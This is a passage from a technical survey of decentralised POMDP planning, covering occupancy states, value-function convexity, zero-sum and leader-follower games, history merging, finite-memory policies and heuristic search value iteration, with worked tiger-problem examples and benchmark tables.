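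The statistic grows exponentially with the horizon, so "polynomial" here does not mean polynomial in the horizon. After three growls, five agents in the tiger problem need only 120 sums between them, but the statistic has 2 × 8⁵ = 65,536 entries. By the last step of a ten-step task, it would have 2⁴⁶ entries, or about 7 × 10¹³. Long horizons therefore also require the planner to merge histories.

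The team decision problem is also still NP-hard. To choose agent 1's rule correctly, the planner needs the value of agent 2's best reply to every rule that agent 1 might adopt. Representing that value exactly may need one linear function for each of agent 2's rules, up to nine after one growl and up to 43 million after four. A backup takes little computation when the planner keeps few functions, but its estimate may then be too low.

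The algorithm that Peralez and colleagues tested, a version of oSARSA, keeps only one linear function per choice. It repeatedly builds a policy from the first choice to the last, then updates its value estimates in reverse order. With a single function, the rule that looks best for agent 1 is the best reply to agent 2's current rule, so the local optima of the shortcut return. To try to escape them, the algorithm makes some choices at random or from simple heuristic policies, and it sometimes accepts a worse policy, with a probability that falls over time. It approaches an optimal policy in the limit but is not guaranteed to find one in a fixed running time.

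### Results with two and more agents

Peralez and colleagues compared two versions of oSARSA, one choosing a rule for one agent at a time and the other using integer programming to choose for all agents at once. Each run had one processor core and an hour. They also tested two standard methods in which agents learn separately, advantage actor-critic and independent Q-learning. The table gives some of the results, each the best of three runs:

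| Problem | Agents | Horizon | One agent at a time | All agents at once | Better of the two separate learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 100 | 170.91 | 169.30 | −165.42 |
| Box pushing | 2 | 100 | 2,366.21 | 1,895.16 | 599.97 |
| Mars rovers | 2 | 100 | 255.18 | out of time | 152.52 |
| Tiger | 3 | 10 | 11.29 | out of time | −9.82 |
| Tiger | 5 | 10 | 2.41 | out of time | −126.62 |
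| Recycling robots | 5 | 10 | 133.84 | 133.84 | 74.50 |
| Recycling robots | 7 | 10 | 185.50 | out of time | 91.07 |
| Meeting, 2 × 2 grid | 4 | 10 | 4.09 | out of time | 1.84 |

With two agents, the sequential version did better than the other version in 13 of 28 cases (seven problems at four horizons each) and tied in the other 15. It did better at every horizon of box pushing and Mars rovers, the two problems with the most world states. This advantage is less general than the paper's claim that the sequential version outperforms the other on every two-agent problem.

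The difference was much clearer in larger teams. Peralez and colleagues report 22 combinations of problem, team size and horizon with three to seven agents. The sequential version produced a policy for all of them, while the version with integer programming ran out of time on 17. On the five that both completed, they tied four times and the sequential version won once. Its main advantage in large teams was therefore finishing enough backups to find a policy at all. The separate learners are a weak comparison on the tiger problem, because with five agents and ten steps both scored below −120, while a team that only listens would get −20.

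The reported values are the best that the algorithm found, and at least one is not optimal. For the tiger problem with five agents, the algorithm found policies worth −0.16 at horizon 6 and −5.43 at horizon 8. But the team could get −4.16 over eight steps by following the six-step policy and then listening twice, for a reward of −2 each time.

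## The shape of the optimal value function and its dependence on a shared reward

There are infinitely many occupancy states, so the planner cannot solve Bellman's equation at each one separately. It must apply what it has computed at one occupancy state to others. It can do this for a team because the optimal value is piecewise linear and convex, meaning that it equals the maximum of finitely many linear functions of the occupancy state. Dibangoye and colleagues proved this in 2013.

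### A fixed policy has linear value

When every decision rule from step t onward is fixed, β(s, θ) is again the reward the team can expect from world state s and joint history θ. The expected reward from occupancy state ξ is the average Σ ξ(s, θ) · β(s, θ), which is linear in ξ. The optimal value is the highest such sum over all joint policies for the remaining steps. Deterministic policies suffice for a team, and there are finitely many of them, so the optimal value is a maximum of finitely many linear functions.

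The full proof by Dibangoye and colleagues builds these functions backwards as vectors, with one entry for each pair of a world state and a joint history. After the last step, the only vector is zero everywhere. Suppose a finite set Λₜ₊₁ of vectors gives the optimal value at step t + 1. Take any decision rule d and any vector β′ in Λₜ₊₁, write a for d(θ), and define

β(s, θ) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · o(z | a, s′) · β′(s′, (θ, a, z))

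where the sum runs over next states and joint observations. The expected reward R(ξ, d) and the next occupancy state τ(ξ, d) are both linear in ξ. The sum Σ ξ(s, θ) · β(s, θ) therefore equals R(ξ, d) plus the value of β′ at τ(ξ, d). Bellman's equation takes the maximum of this total over d and β′, so

Vₜ(ξ) = max over β in Λₜ of Σ ξ(s, θ) · β(s, θ)

where Λₜ contains one vector for each pair of a rule and a vector from the next step. Λₜ is finite, which completes the induction.

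The tiger problem at horizon 2 gives a small example. At step 0 the histories are empty, so the occupancy state is just the probability b that the tiger starts on the left. The planner has 81 vectors for the last step and 9 × 81 = 729 for the first, one for each joint policy. Only five of the 729 are ever best. The table gives the three that matter when b is at least 0.5, and the other two are mirror images:

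| Joint policy | Value if the tiger is on the left | Value if the tiger is on the right | Best when b is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Listen twice** | −4 | −4 | 0.5 to 0.585 |
| **Listen, then each agent opens the right door if it heard left and otherwise listens** | 14.7 | −30.325 | 0.585 to 0.868 |
| **Both open the right door, then listen** | 18 | −52 | above 0.868 |

The complete set of vectors is as large as the list of joint policies, so the theorem doesn't save any work by itself. Planning takes less work only because the planner needs few of the vectors.

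### The difference from a single agent

In 1973, Smallwood and Sondik proved that the optimal value of a finite-horizon POMDP is piecewise linear and convex in the belief state. Their vectors have one entry per world state. To build a vector for step t, the agent picks an action a and then, for each observation z separately, a vector α_z from the next step's set:

α(s) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · o(z | a, s′) · α_z(s′)

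The agent sees the observation before it continues, so it can choose a different continuation for each one. At a given belief, it therefore compares the available vectors once for each pair of action and observation.

The vector β′ in the team's formula has no index z because it already has an entry for every joint history at the next step. All of those entries come from one decentralised policy, which would no longer be true if entries from different vectors were combined. In the tiger problem, taking the best entries for each joint history would give the central controller's value of 12.815 at the last step, which the team cannot reach. A backup for a team therefore has to choose one decentralised rule for all the joint histories at once, which is the NP-hard problem of the previous section.

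### Bounds from a few solved points

A planner that has only some of the vectors can still compute a lower bound on the optimal value at any occupancy state. Each vector is the value of a policy that the team could follow, so the optimal value is at least the largest sum given by the vectors it has.

Suppose the planner has solved only b = 0.7, where the second policy in the table is best with a value of 1.19. That policy's vector gives 5.70 at b = 0.8, which is the true value, and 10.20 at b = 0.9, where the true value is 11. It is less accurate at b = 0.5, where it gives −7.81 and the true value is −4. A backup at b = 0.5 would add the vector for listening twice and close that gap. Dibangoye and colleagues start with a single vector that assumes the worst possible reward at every remaining step, which gives a value of −202 here.

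Upper bounds use convexity. If v₁ and v₂ are upper bounds at ξ₁ and ξ₂, then

V(λξ₁ + (1 − λ)ξ₂) ≤ λv₁ + (1 − λ)v₂

for any λ between 0 and 1. The reason is that a planner told which of the two occupancy states applied could choose a separate policy for each, and this extra information cannot hurt a team.

Finding the lowest bound of this kind requires a linear program over all the solved points. The sawtooth bound is looser but quicker to compute, because it combines one solved point at a time with the corners. A corner is an occupancy state with all its probability on a single pair of state and history, and its initial bound is the MDP value of that state. Write v*(ξ) for the average of the corner values weighted by ξ. A solved point ξ with upper bound v then gives, at another occupancy state ξ′,

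V(ξ′) ≤ v*(ξ′) + (v − v*(ξ)) · D(ξ, ξ′)

D(ξ, ξ′) = min of ξ′(s, θ) / ξ(s, θ) over the pairs with ξ(s, θ) > 0

D is the largest weight ξ can have in a mixture that produces ξ′. The planner uses the lowest bound from all its solved points, or v*(ξ′) if that is lower.

In the example, a controller that sees the tiger's position before each decision earns 20 twice, so both corners start at 40. Suppose the planner has also found a value of −4 at b = 0.5. For b = 0.7, D is the smaller of 0.7/0.5 and 0.3/0.5, which is 0.6. The bound is 40 − 44 × 0.6 = 13.6, while the true value is 1.19. Most of the error comes from the corner values. Replacing them with their true value, 18, would lower the bound to 4.8.

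Both kinds of bound are informative only where occupancy states overlap. Because histories include actions, the tiger problem's occupancy states after "both listen" and "both open the left door" share no non-zero entries, so D is zero and solving one gives no information about the other. Merging histories creates more overlap, but some ways of merging lose convexity.

### Planning with approximate occupancy states

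A planner may also save work by replacing the exact occupancy states with simpler ones. In 2013 Dibangoye and colleagues bounded what this can cost. They measure the distance d between two occupancy states by the amount of probability that must move to turn one into the other, and write D for the sum of these distances over all steps. (This D is unrelated to the sawtooth ratio.) If planning with the approximate occupancy states produces policy π̃, and π is optimal, then

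V(π̃) ≥ V(π) − T · D · ‖r‖

where ‖r‖ is the difference between the largest and smallest rewards. The proof changes π into π̃ one step at a time. At each step, it compares the linear functions of the two policies at the exact and approximate occupancy states, and the loss is at most T · d · ‖r‖.

The guarantee is weak unless the approximation is very good. In the tiger problem ‖r‖ is 121, so at horizon 3 a total distance of 0.01 permits a loss of 3.63, when the optimal value is 5.19. If the planner treated the growls after the first step as random, the distance at that step alone would be 0.4725. The bound would then permit a loss of about 171, although a team that only listens loses no more than 11.19. The theorem is most useful when D is zero, because it then shows that a simplification loses no value.

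The bound also grows with the horizon, so it gives no guarantee for tasks without a fixed end. For such tasks with discounted rewards, Dibangoye, Buffet and Charpillet (2014), in *Error-Bounded Approximations for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decentralized POMDPs*, introduce a framework for monitoring the errors from approximating both the occupancy states and the choice of decision rules. The accumulated error stays finite because late mistakes affect only heavily discounted rewards.

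### When one player's gain is the other's loss

The value of a fixed joint policy is linear in the occupancy state for any number of agents and any reward functions, as Delage, Buffet and colleagues (2022) point out in *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*. The convexity proof uses the shared reward only to put all the agents' choices under a single maximum.

In a two-player zero-sum game, player 2's reward is the negative of player 1's, and Bellman's equation becomes

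Vₜ(ξ) = max over d¹ of min over d² of [ R(ξ, d¹, d²) + Vₜ₊₁(τ(ξ, d¹, d²)) ]

The rules may now have to be random, since an opponent can exploit a predictable player. At the last step, the minimum of linear functions is concave, so the value is a maximum of concave functions, which may be neither convex nor concave.

A guessing game shows how convexity fails. Each player tosses a coin and sees only its own. Player 1's coin lands heads with probability p and player 2's with probability q. Each player then guesses the other's coin and wins 1 from its opponent if it is right. The best guess is the more likely side, so the game's value to player 1 is max(q, 1 − q) − max(p, 1 − p). When q = 0.5, the value is −0.5 at p = 0 and at p = 1, because player 2 always guesses correctly, and 0 at p = 0.5. The occupancy state for p = 0.5 is the average of the other two, but its value is higher than theirs.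 Averaging occupancy states discards information, which can never help a team, but here it helps player 1 because the information was useful to player 2.

The value in this game is still concave in p and convex in q. Wiggers, Oliehoek and Roijers (2016), in *Structure in the Value Function of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games of Incomplete Information*, proved that this pattern holds in general. They split the occupancy state into the probabilities of player 1's private histories and the distribution of everything else given each history. If player 2's rule is fixed, player 1 picks its best action separately for each history, so the value is linear in the probabilities of those histories. Player 2 chooses the rule that makes this value smallest, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. Swapping the players in this argument shows that the value is convex in the probabilities of player 2's histories.

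This result relates only occupancy states that share the same conditional distributions, so solving one occupancy state gives no bound at most others. Delage and colleagues proved that the optimal value is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a constant times the distance between two occupancy states. A planner can therefore extend a bound to any occupancy state by adding a penalty for the distance. The resulting bounds converge in theory but are loose in practice. In the experiments of *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs*, a search using these bounds reached its two-hour limit on an adversarial tiger game at horizon 5 with the value bounded only between −3.54 and 1.13. A point-based method found a value of −0.96.

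That method relies on a stronger property, which *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs* established in 2023. Fix player 1's remaining policy. Player 2 can find its best reply separately for each of its own private histories, so the policy guarantees player 1

Σ P(θ²) · min over α of α(c)

where c is the distribution over world states and player 1's histories given θ², and each α is a linear function. The optimal value is the maximum of these guarantees over player 1's policies. If the planner describes the occupancy state as a distribution over the conditionals c, every guarantee is linear and convexity returns. In the coin game, p = 0, p = 0.5 and p = 1 give player 2 three different beliefs, so the middle case is no longer the average of the others. The average is now a game in which player 2 knows whether p is 0 or 1, and its value is −0.5, as linearity requires.

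### Who can know the occupancy state in a zero-sum game

Any member of a team could compute the occupancy state at run time if the planner gave it the whole plan, but a player in a zero-sum game cannot, because the occupancy state depends on the opponent's rules, which the opponent has no reason to reveal. *HSVI for zs-POSGs using Concavity, Convexity and Lipschitz Properties* (2021), an earlier version of the work by Delage and colleagues, defines a surrogate game in which both players know the occupancy state. The surrogate has the same value as the original game. But in the original game player 1 cannot carry out a strategy that depends on the occupancy state, so the planner has to keep additional records from which to recover a usable strategy.

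Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues (2025), in *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs*, object that this kind of surrogate does not preserve the original game's equilibria. They replace the occupancy state with one occupancy set per player. Player 1's set contains every occupancy state consistent with player 1's past rules, whatever player 2 has done. Player 1 can compute this set during play because it knows its own rules. The set changes only when player 1 chooses a rule, so the new game is transition-independent, like the robot problems in which no agent affects another. The two players' sets share exactly one member, the true occupancy state.

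Escudie and colleagues prove that the new game preserves the value of every pair of policies, the equilibria, and the limits on what each player can observe. A point-based method on this game matched or outperformed earlier methods on standard benchmarks. However, an occupancy set is hard to compute with because it contains an occupancy state for every way the opponent might have played.

### Conservative policy iteration

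A method from October 2026 avoids representing the optimal value function at all. Escudie and colleagues, in *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs*, keep one policy for each player and repeat three operations:

1. Follow the current pair of policies forward from the start distribution and compute the occupancy states they produce.
2. Work backwards through these occupancy states. At each one, use a linear program to find the rule that guarantees each player the most if its own later rules stay as they are.
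3. Mix each new rule into the player's current rule with a small weight, and add some random exploration so that no action's probability falls to zero.

A player's later rules are fixed during an update, so the value they guarantee is a single linear function of the distribution over conditionals described above. This lets the algorithm work with one such function at a time instead of a growing collection. Only the planner uses occupancy states; during play, each player acts on its private history and any public observations. The policies converge to an equilibrium with probability 1 if the local updates are exact, exploration covers enough of the game, and the weights shrink at a suitable rate.

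The experiments measured exploitability, which is how much a player could gain by switching to its best reply. The comparison includes point-based value iteration and CFR+, a method of repeated regret reduction known from poker:

| Problem | Horizon | Value found by conservative policy iteration | Its exploitability | Point-based value iteration | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast channel | 10 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
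| Broadcast channel | 100 | 1.06 | 0.03 | out of time | 0.2 |
| Matching pennies | 50 | 10 | 0 | out of time | 0.03 |
| Recycling robots | 10 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Recycling robots | 100 | 4.9 | 0.68 | out of time | 2 |
| Adversarial tiger | 10 | −1.97 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The new method's advantage is clearest at long horizons. At horizon 10, point-based value iteration still produced policies that were slightly harder to exploit on the recycling and tiger problems. At horizon 100, conservative policy iteration took about a fifth as long as CFR+ on the broadcast channel and a third as long on the recycling problem. These times overstate the difference in planning speed because they include measuring exploitability, which CFR+ must do separately. An exploitability of 0.68 on a game worth 4.9 is far from an exact solution.

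### A leader and a follower

Games in which each player has its own reward function lie between those with shared rewards and those with opposed rewards. In *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games*, Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues (2025) study the case in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower chooses its best reply, breaking ties in the leader's favour. Both players see the world state but not each other's actions.

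Ordinary backward induction fails here. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to continue or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. A planner working backwards has the leader take the money at its last opportunity. The follower anticipates this and stops earlier, so the leader does best to stop at once for a payoff of 1. If the leader instead commits to continuing, the follower has a reason to continue too. So the leader's best rule at a late step depends on how that rule affects the follower's earlier choices.

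The reduction therefore plans over credible sets, each containing the occupancy states that the leader's past rules could have produced, one for each way the follower might have acted. The next set depends only on the current set and the leader's next rule, so the process is deterministic. The planner assigns no reward until the horizon, because only the leader's complete policy determines what the follower will do. It then finds the occupancy states with the highest total reward for the follower and, among those, picks the one that is best for the leader. The leader can keep track of the credible set during play because the set depends only on its own rules. The follower knows both policies, so it could compute the actual occupancy state.

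Dibangoye and colleagues prove that this reduction is lossless and that finding the leader's best memoryless deterministic policy is NP-hard. They also state that the leader's optimal value function is uniformly continuous, so similar credible sets have similar values, and use this to derive an error bound for point-based planning.

The continuity claim appears too strong. Suppose the leader in a one-step game plays action A with probability x. The follower earns x by cooperating or 0.5 by refusing, and the leader earns 1 if the follower cooperates and 0 otherwise. At x = 0.5 the follower is indifferent and breaks the tie in the leader's favour, so the leader earns 1. At x = 0.499 the follower refuses and the leader earns 0, although the two credible sets are almost identical. The error bound is therefore doubtful wherever a small change in the leader's policy can change the follower's reply.

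In the experiments, planning over credible sets gave the leader 4.67 in the centipede game at horizon 6, compared with 1 for backward induction. In another game that rewards memory, the leader got 0 with a history-dependent policy and −2,000 without one. Where the players' interests coincided, the extra computation did not improve the value. On the broadcast channel at horizon 6, both methods reached 5.93, but history-dependent planning took 208.6 seconds and backward induction took 0.09 seconds.

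## Merging private histories that carry the same information

Unlike a belief state, the occupancy state grows exponentially with the horizon. Decision rules and value vectors grow with it, since they also need an entry for every history. Much of this growth is avoidable because different private histories often give an agent exactly the same information, and the planner can treat those histories as one.

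### Equivalent histories

Oliehoek and other researchers showed how to merge such histories in 2009, and Dibangoye and colleagues later applied the idea to occupancy states. Let θⁱ and φⁱ be two private histories of agent i, and write θ⁻ⁱ for its teammates' histories. The two are locally probabilistically equivalent at occupancy state ξ if

P(s, θ⁻ⁱ | θⁱ, ξ) = P(s, θ⁻ⁱ | φⁱ, ξ)

for every world state s and every θ⁻ⁱ. After either history, agent i has the same beliefs about the world and about what its teammates have experienced. One history may still be more likely than the other.

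The planner groups equivalent histories, labels each group with one of its histories, and adds up the probabilities within each group. This gives the compact occupancy state, a probability distribution over pairs of a world state and a joint label (one label per agent).

In an example from the 2016 paper, one agent in the tiger problem listens at the first step while the other opens a door. The problem resets, both observations are random, and all eight entries of the occupancy state are 0.125. If agent 1 hears a growl from the left, the tiger may be on either side and agent 2 may have heard either growl, and each of these four cases has probability 0.25. The same is true if agent 1 hears a growl from the right, so its two histories are equivalent, as are agent 2's. Each agent therefore needs only one label, and the eight entries shrink to two, 0.5 for each position of the tiger. The compact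 occupancy state is identical to the start distribution.

If both agents listen, no histories merge after one step. After an agent hears a growl from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left and the partner also heard it there is 72%. After a growl from the right, it is only 13%. After a second round of listening, "left, then right" and "right, then left" are equivalent, because both leave the agent at even odds about the tiger and give the same probabilities for its partner's histories. Each agent then needs three labels for its four histories, and the occupancy state shrinks from 32 entries to 18. While both agents only listen, only the number of growls from each side matters. After nine steps, each agent needs ten labels, and the compact occupancy state has 200 entries instead of 524,288.

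Whether two histories are equivalent depends on the plan. In the earlier variant, agent 2 opens the right door at the second step if its first growl came from the left. The probability that agent 2 opened the door is 74.5% if agent 1 hears left and then right, but 50% if it hears right and then left. These two histories are no longer equivalent, so the planner has to test for equivalence at each occupancy state.

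### Why merging loses nothing

The proof works backwards from the last step. With the teammates' rules held fixed, agent i's expected reward for action aⁱ after history θⁱ is

Σ P(s, θ⁻ⁱ | θⁱ, ξ) · r(s, aⁱ, d⁻ⁱ(θ⁻ⁱ))

where d⁻ⁱ stands for the teammates' rules. Two equivalent histories give the same sum for every action, so the same action is best after both. At an earlier step, the agent chooses a policy tree for all the remaining steps instead of a single action. The value of a tree is again an average over s and θ⁻ⁱ with the same probabilities, so one tree is best after both histories.

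Starting from an optimal joint policy, agent 1 can switch to one tree for each of its groups, then agent 2 can do the same, and so on. No replacement lowers the value, so some optimal joint policy depends only on labels. Histories with zero probability can receive any action, because they contribute nothing to the value.

The planner can also merge histories at each step, computing each compact occupancy state from the previous one without going back to full histories. If two equivalent histories continue with the same action and observation, the longer histories are equivalent too, because the update starts from the same probabilities. The proof follows an earlier one by Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs* (2013), who used this kind of merging in GMAA*-ICE and reported exponential speedups.

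Merging is one way to summarise a history. Dibangoye, Buffet and Simonin, in *Structural Results for Cooperative Decentralized Control Models* (2015), give two conditions that together make any summary sufficient for choosing an agent's actions:

- The current summary, action and observation determine the probabilities of the next summary as well as the full history would.
- The summary determines the expected reward of each action.

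In an example that illustrates the two conditions, three agents must reach a goal and receive noisy observations. An agent's latest observation meets the first condition, since the next summary is the next observation. It fails the second, because earlier observations also give information about whether the team has reached the goal. The probability of being at the goal meets the second condition because it determines the reward, but it fails the first because the agent cannot update it without knowing more about where the team might be. The distribution over world states and teammates' histories, which local equivalence is based on, meets both conditions.

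### Grouping histories by their recent past

Testing local equivalence takes a lot of computation. For each pair of histories, the planner compares probabilities for every combination of world state and teammates' histories. In the tiger problem after nine steps, one pair can require 1,024 comparisons.

Truncation equivalence makes the test cheaper by grouping histories that agree over the last m steps, provided that all of them are also locally equivalent. The planner finds m for each occupancy state as follows:

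1. Start with m = 0.
2. For every agent, check whether all histories that have non-zero probability and share their last m actions and observations are locally equivalent.
3. If they are, stop. Otherwise, increase m by one and repeat the check.

The procedure ends at m = t at the latest, because two different histories at step t must differ somewhere. The pseudocode in the 2016 paper's appendix goes through the pairs of histories only once, so it can stop at a window that is too short. The main text correctly repeats the check after each increase in m.

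After the reset in the example, m = 0 is enough. After two rounds of listening, m must be 2, because "left, left" and "right, left" end in the same growl but lead to different beliefs. Truncation therefore gives "left, right" and "right, left" separate labels, although they are locally equivalent. At any occupancy state, truncation never needs fewer labels than local equivalence and may need more.

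In return, the planner can find a history's group by looking at its last m steps. This also makes bounds easier to reuse. Each entry of a compact value vector is the value of a set of policy trees, one per label, from one world state. To use the vector at another occupancy state, the planner gives each history the tree of the label it matches. The team could follow the resulting policy, so its value is a valid lower bound. With local equivalence, a history that had zero probability at the old occupancy state has no useful match and gets a worst-case value, which is −101 per remaining step in the tiger problem. The same history can match a label through its recent steps under truncation equivalence, and it then gets that label's value.

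An upper bound still holds after an occupancy state is moved onto another set of labels. The move may merge histories that are not equivalent, but this takes information away from the agents, which cannot raise the team's value.

After merging, the optimal value is no longer a piecewise linear and convex function of the compact occupancy state, because different occupancy states have different labels. In the tiger problem, the compact state has eight entries after both agents listen and two after a reset, so the planner cannot average these states entry by entry. Dibangoye and colleagues said in their 2013 conference paper that the reduction would preserve this property, but the 2016 paper corrects this. Its algorithm defines the bounds on full occupancy states, where convexity holds, and uses labels only to store and evaluate the bounds.

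### How many labels remain

The 2016 paper reports the total number of joint labels that the same search algorithm kept under each notion:

| Problem | Truncation equivalence | Local equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| **Recycling robots** | 6 | 38 |
| **Broadcast channel** | 4 | 20 |
| **Tiger, horizon 6** | 30 | 126 |

Truncation merges less than local equivalence at any one occupancy state, but its total label counts are lower. The totals cover all the bounds stored during the search, and these bounds can share labels because the same short suffixes recur at many occupancy states. In the recycling problem, the number of labels kept growing with the horizon under local equivalence but never exceeded six under truncation.

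The recycling robots are independent agents, so each robot needs only its latest observation, and four joint labels would be enough. The algorithm kept six because its histories include actions. For the tiger problem, Dibangoye and colleagues assume, without proof, that some optimal policy repeats every three steps and depends only on the last three actions and observations.

### What equivalence misses

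The same researchers warn that both notions can miss a short summary that exists, for instance when the important observations are not the most recent ones. This problem is especially severe for truncation. Suppose a robot learns at the first step which of two doors to open at the end, then receives ten random observations with two possible values each. Local equivalence needs two labels, but a window that reaches back to the first step has to distinguish 2¹¹ = 2,048 histories.

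Local equivalence can also keep histories separate when their differences no longer matter. Suppose both tiger agents listen and then both open the left door. The reset makes their first growls irrelevant, but the growls are still correlated. If agent 1 heard its growl from the left, agent 2 did too with probability 74.5%. The definition compares probabilities of the teammates' complete histories, so each agent keeps two labels and the compact occupancy state has eight entries. Two entries would be enough, since a shared random signal cannot improve on a team's best deterministic policy. Truncation does worse here because it merges no histories.

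Even relevant information may not change what an agent should do. In the two-step tiger problem, the best policy is to listen again after either growl, but neither notion merges the two histories because they lead to very different beliefs. To exploit this, a planner has to decide which differences between histories to keep.

### A fixed number of labels

MacDermed and Isbell, in *Point Based Value Iteration with Optimal Belief Compression for Dec-POMDPs* (2013), give each agent a fixed number of labels and let the planner choose how to use them. They split every step of the problem into two phases:

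1. The agents act on their current labels. The world changes, the team earns its reward, and each agent receives an observation.
2. Each agent chooses a new label based on its old label and the observation. The world does not change, and the reward is zero.

The agent can no longer distinguish histories that receive the same label. The rule for assigning labels is part of the policy, so the planner judges a merger by its effect on future reward. MacDermed and Isbell call this compression optimal but not lossless, because it makes the best use of a limited number of labels.

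In the three-step tiger problem, the best policy has a value of 5.19 and needs only three labels per agent: one for two growls from the left, one for two from the right and one for a growl from each side. With two labels, an agent must treat at least two of these cases alike. For example, if both agents open the right door after two growls from the left and listen otherwise, the value falls to −0.24.

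The planner's problem now has a fixed size. With three labels per agent, its distribution for the tiger problem has 18 entries in the first phase and 72 in the second, at every step. Because the labels stay the same throughout, the planner can again represent the value as a maximum of linear functions and use a point-based POMDP method, even for tasks without a fixed end. The planner still has to choose a whole decision rule in each phase. MacDermed and Isbell do this with an integer program. When they let its variables take fractional values, the solution still consisted of whole numbers more than 98% of the time. They reported better results than all existing algorithms on all but one of the standard infinite-horizon benchmarks.

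### Policies with finite memory

Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) point out in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** that even after lossless merging, a policy may need an action for exponentially many histories. Their planner therefore combines merging with a sliding window of recent observations. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, object that such planners lose anything important that happened before the window. This objection applies to fixed windows, but the procedure for truncation equivalence lengthens its window when necessary.

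Sinha and colleagues' method, from April 2026, gives each agent a few memory states. Each agent follows a rule that maps its current observation and memory state to an action and a next memory state. With two memory states per agent, the planner's distribution for the tiger problem has 32 entries at every step.

The algorithm repeatedly works backwards through the task and improves one agent's rule at a time. This kind of search easily stops at a poor joint policy, so the researchers add two safeguards. One is to mix each new rule into the old one instead of replacing it, which keeps more situations possible and lets the algorithm continue to learn from them. The other is to replace the expected value of an uncertain return X with

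(1/λ) · log E[e^(λX)]

When λ is positive, this gives extra weight to high returns. The algorithm lowers λ to zero as it runs, so by the end it maximises the ordinary expected reward.

The paper illustrates the effect with a one-step game. Two agents receive 2 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B and −10 if their choices differ. If agent 2 currently chooses A with probability 0.9, agent 1 expects 0.8 from A and −8.4 from B, so it chooses A and the pair receives 2. With λ = 1, the scores are about 1.9 for A and 3.7 for B, so agent 1 switches to B, agent 2 follows, and they receive 6.

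For any fixed λ, no update lowers the objective, and the process converges to a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing its rule at a single step. This is a weak form of optimality for agents with memory, because an improvement may require changing two rules together. For example, an agent may need one rule to record a growl and a later rule to use the record, and neither change helps alone. For a fixed number of agents, each round of updates takes time polynomial in the size of the model and the memory, but the convergence theorem does not bound the number of rounds.

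The table gives results at horizon 50. The last column is the better of two earlier planners, the 2016 algorithm and the sliding-window search:

| Problem | 1 memory state | 2 | 3 | 4 | Better earlier planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tiger** | −80.90 | 54.11 | 71.64 | 69.71 | 81.03 |
| **Box pushing** | 1,112.67 | 1,192.46 | 1,200.06 | 1,204.52 | 1,209.80 |
| **Mars rovers** | 126.43 | 126.34 | 127.24 | not tested | 128.95 |

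Sinha and colleagues describe their method as comparable to the state of the art, which is fair for box pushing and Mars rovers, but the method remained well behind on the tiger problem. An agent with four memory states can do everything that an agent with three can, so the drop from 71.64 with three states to 69.71 with four must come from the search stopping at a worse joint policy.

Both safeguards mattered. On the tiger problem at horizon 100, every version without mixing ended with the agents always listening, which scored −200. Mixing alone scored 91.93, and the full method scored 120.30. On box pushing at the same horizon, mixing alone scored 771 and the full method scored 2,352.

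With one memory state, an agent reacts only to its latest observation and the step number. This works surprisingly well in box pushing because the agent can choose its next action from what it currently sees. It can move forward when it sees empty space, turn when it sees its partner, and push when it sees the large box. The tiger problem has far fewer states and joint policies, but its agents have to remember what they heard. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that how much memory agents need is an important measure of a problem's difficulty, alongside its size.

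## Search algorithms and the problems they have solved

Merging histories makes occupancy states small enough to store, but the planner still has to choose which ones to examine. To make this choice, Dibangoye and colleagues designed feature-based heuristic search value iteration (FB-HSVI) in 2013 and revised it in 2016. The features are the labels of merged histories. FB-HSVI belongs to one of the two main families of search methods for Dec-POMDPs. The other, multi-agent A*, searches over partial policies.

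### What changes from the POMDP algorithm

FB-HSVI adapts heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), which Smith and Simmons introduced for POMDPs in 2004. HSVI keeps upper and lower bounds on the value of every belief state and tightens them through repeated trials. In each trial, it follows a path of belief states from the initial one, then updates the bounds along that path in reverse order.

At each step of the path, HSVI takes the action that looks best under the upper bound. That action can lead to several beliefs, one for each observation, and HSVI visits the one where the gap between the bounds contributes most to the remaining error.

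The occupancy MDP removes the second choice, because each decision rule leads to exactly one next occupancy state. Once both bounds are updated, the gap between them at an occupancy state is also no larger than the gap at the one that follows it. In a POMDP, the gap at a belief depends on the average of the gaps at the possible next beliefs, so closing one of those gaps still leaves the others.

### One trial, step by step

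Write U and L for the upper and lower bounds, and g for the expected reward that the team has collected so far on the current path. U starts as the MDP value. In the 2016 version, L starts as the worst possible reward at every remaining step. A trial begins at b₀ with g = 0 and proceeds as follows:

1. At the current occupancy state ξ, check the two stopping criteria below. If either holds, go to step 5.
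2. Choose the decision rule d with the highest R(ξ, d) + U(τ(ξ, d)).
3. Lower U(ξ) to that sum.
4. Add R(ξ, d) to g, move to τ(ξ, d) and return to step 1.
5. Go back along the path and perform a backup of L at each occupancy state, starting with the last.

The first criterion is U(ξ) ≤ L(ξ), which means the bounds already determine the value of ξ. The second is g + U(ξ) ≤ L(b₀), which means no continuation from ξ can beat the best policy found so far. The second criterion comes from A* and its relatives, and it lets the search abandon an occupancy state whose value is still uncertain if that uncertainty cannot affect the final choice.

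The two-step tiger problem is small enough to trace in full. The table shows the bounds at b₀ after each trial if the planner does not merge histories:

| Trial | First joint action | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the search** | | 40 | −202 |
| **1** | Both listen | 18 | −4 |
| **2** | Both open the left door | 5 | −4 |
| **3** | Both open the right door | 5 | −4 |
| **4** | Both listen | −4 | −4 |

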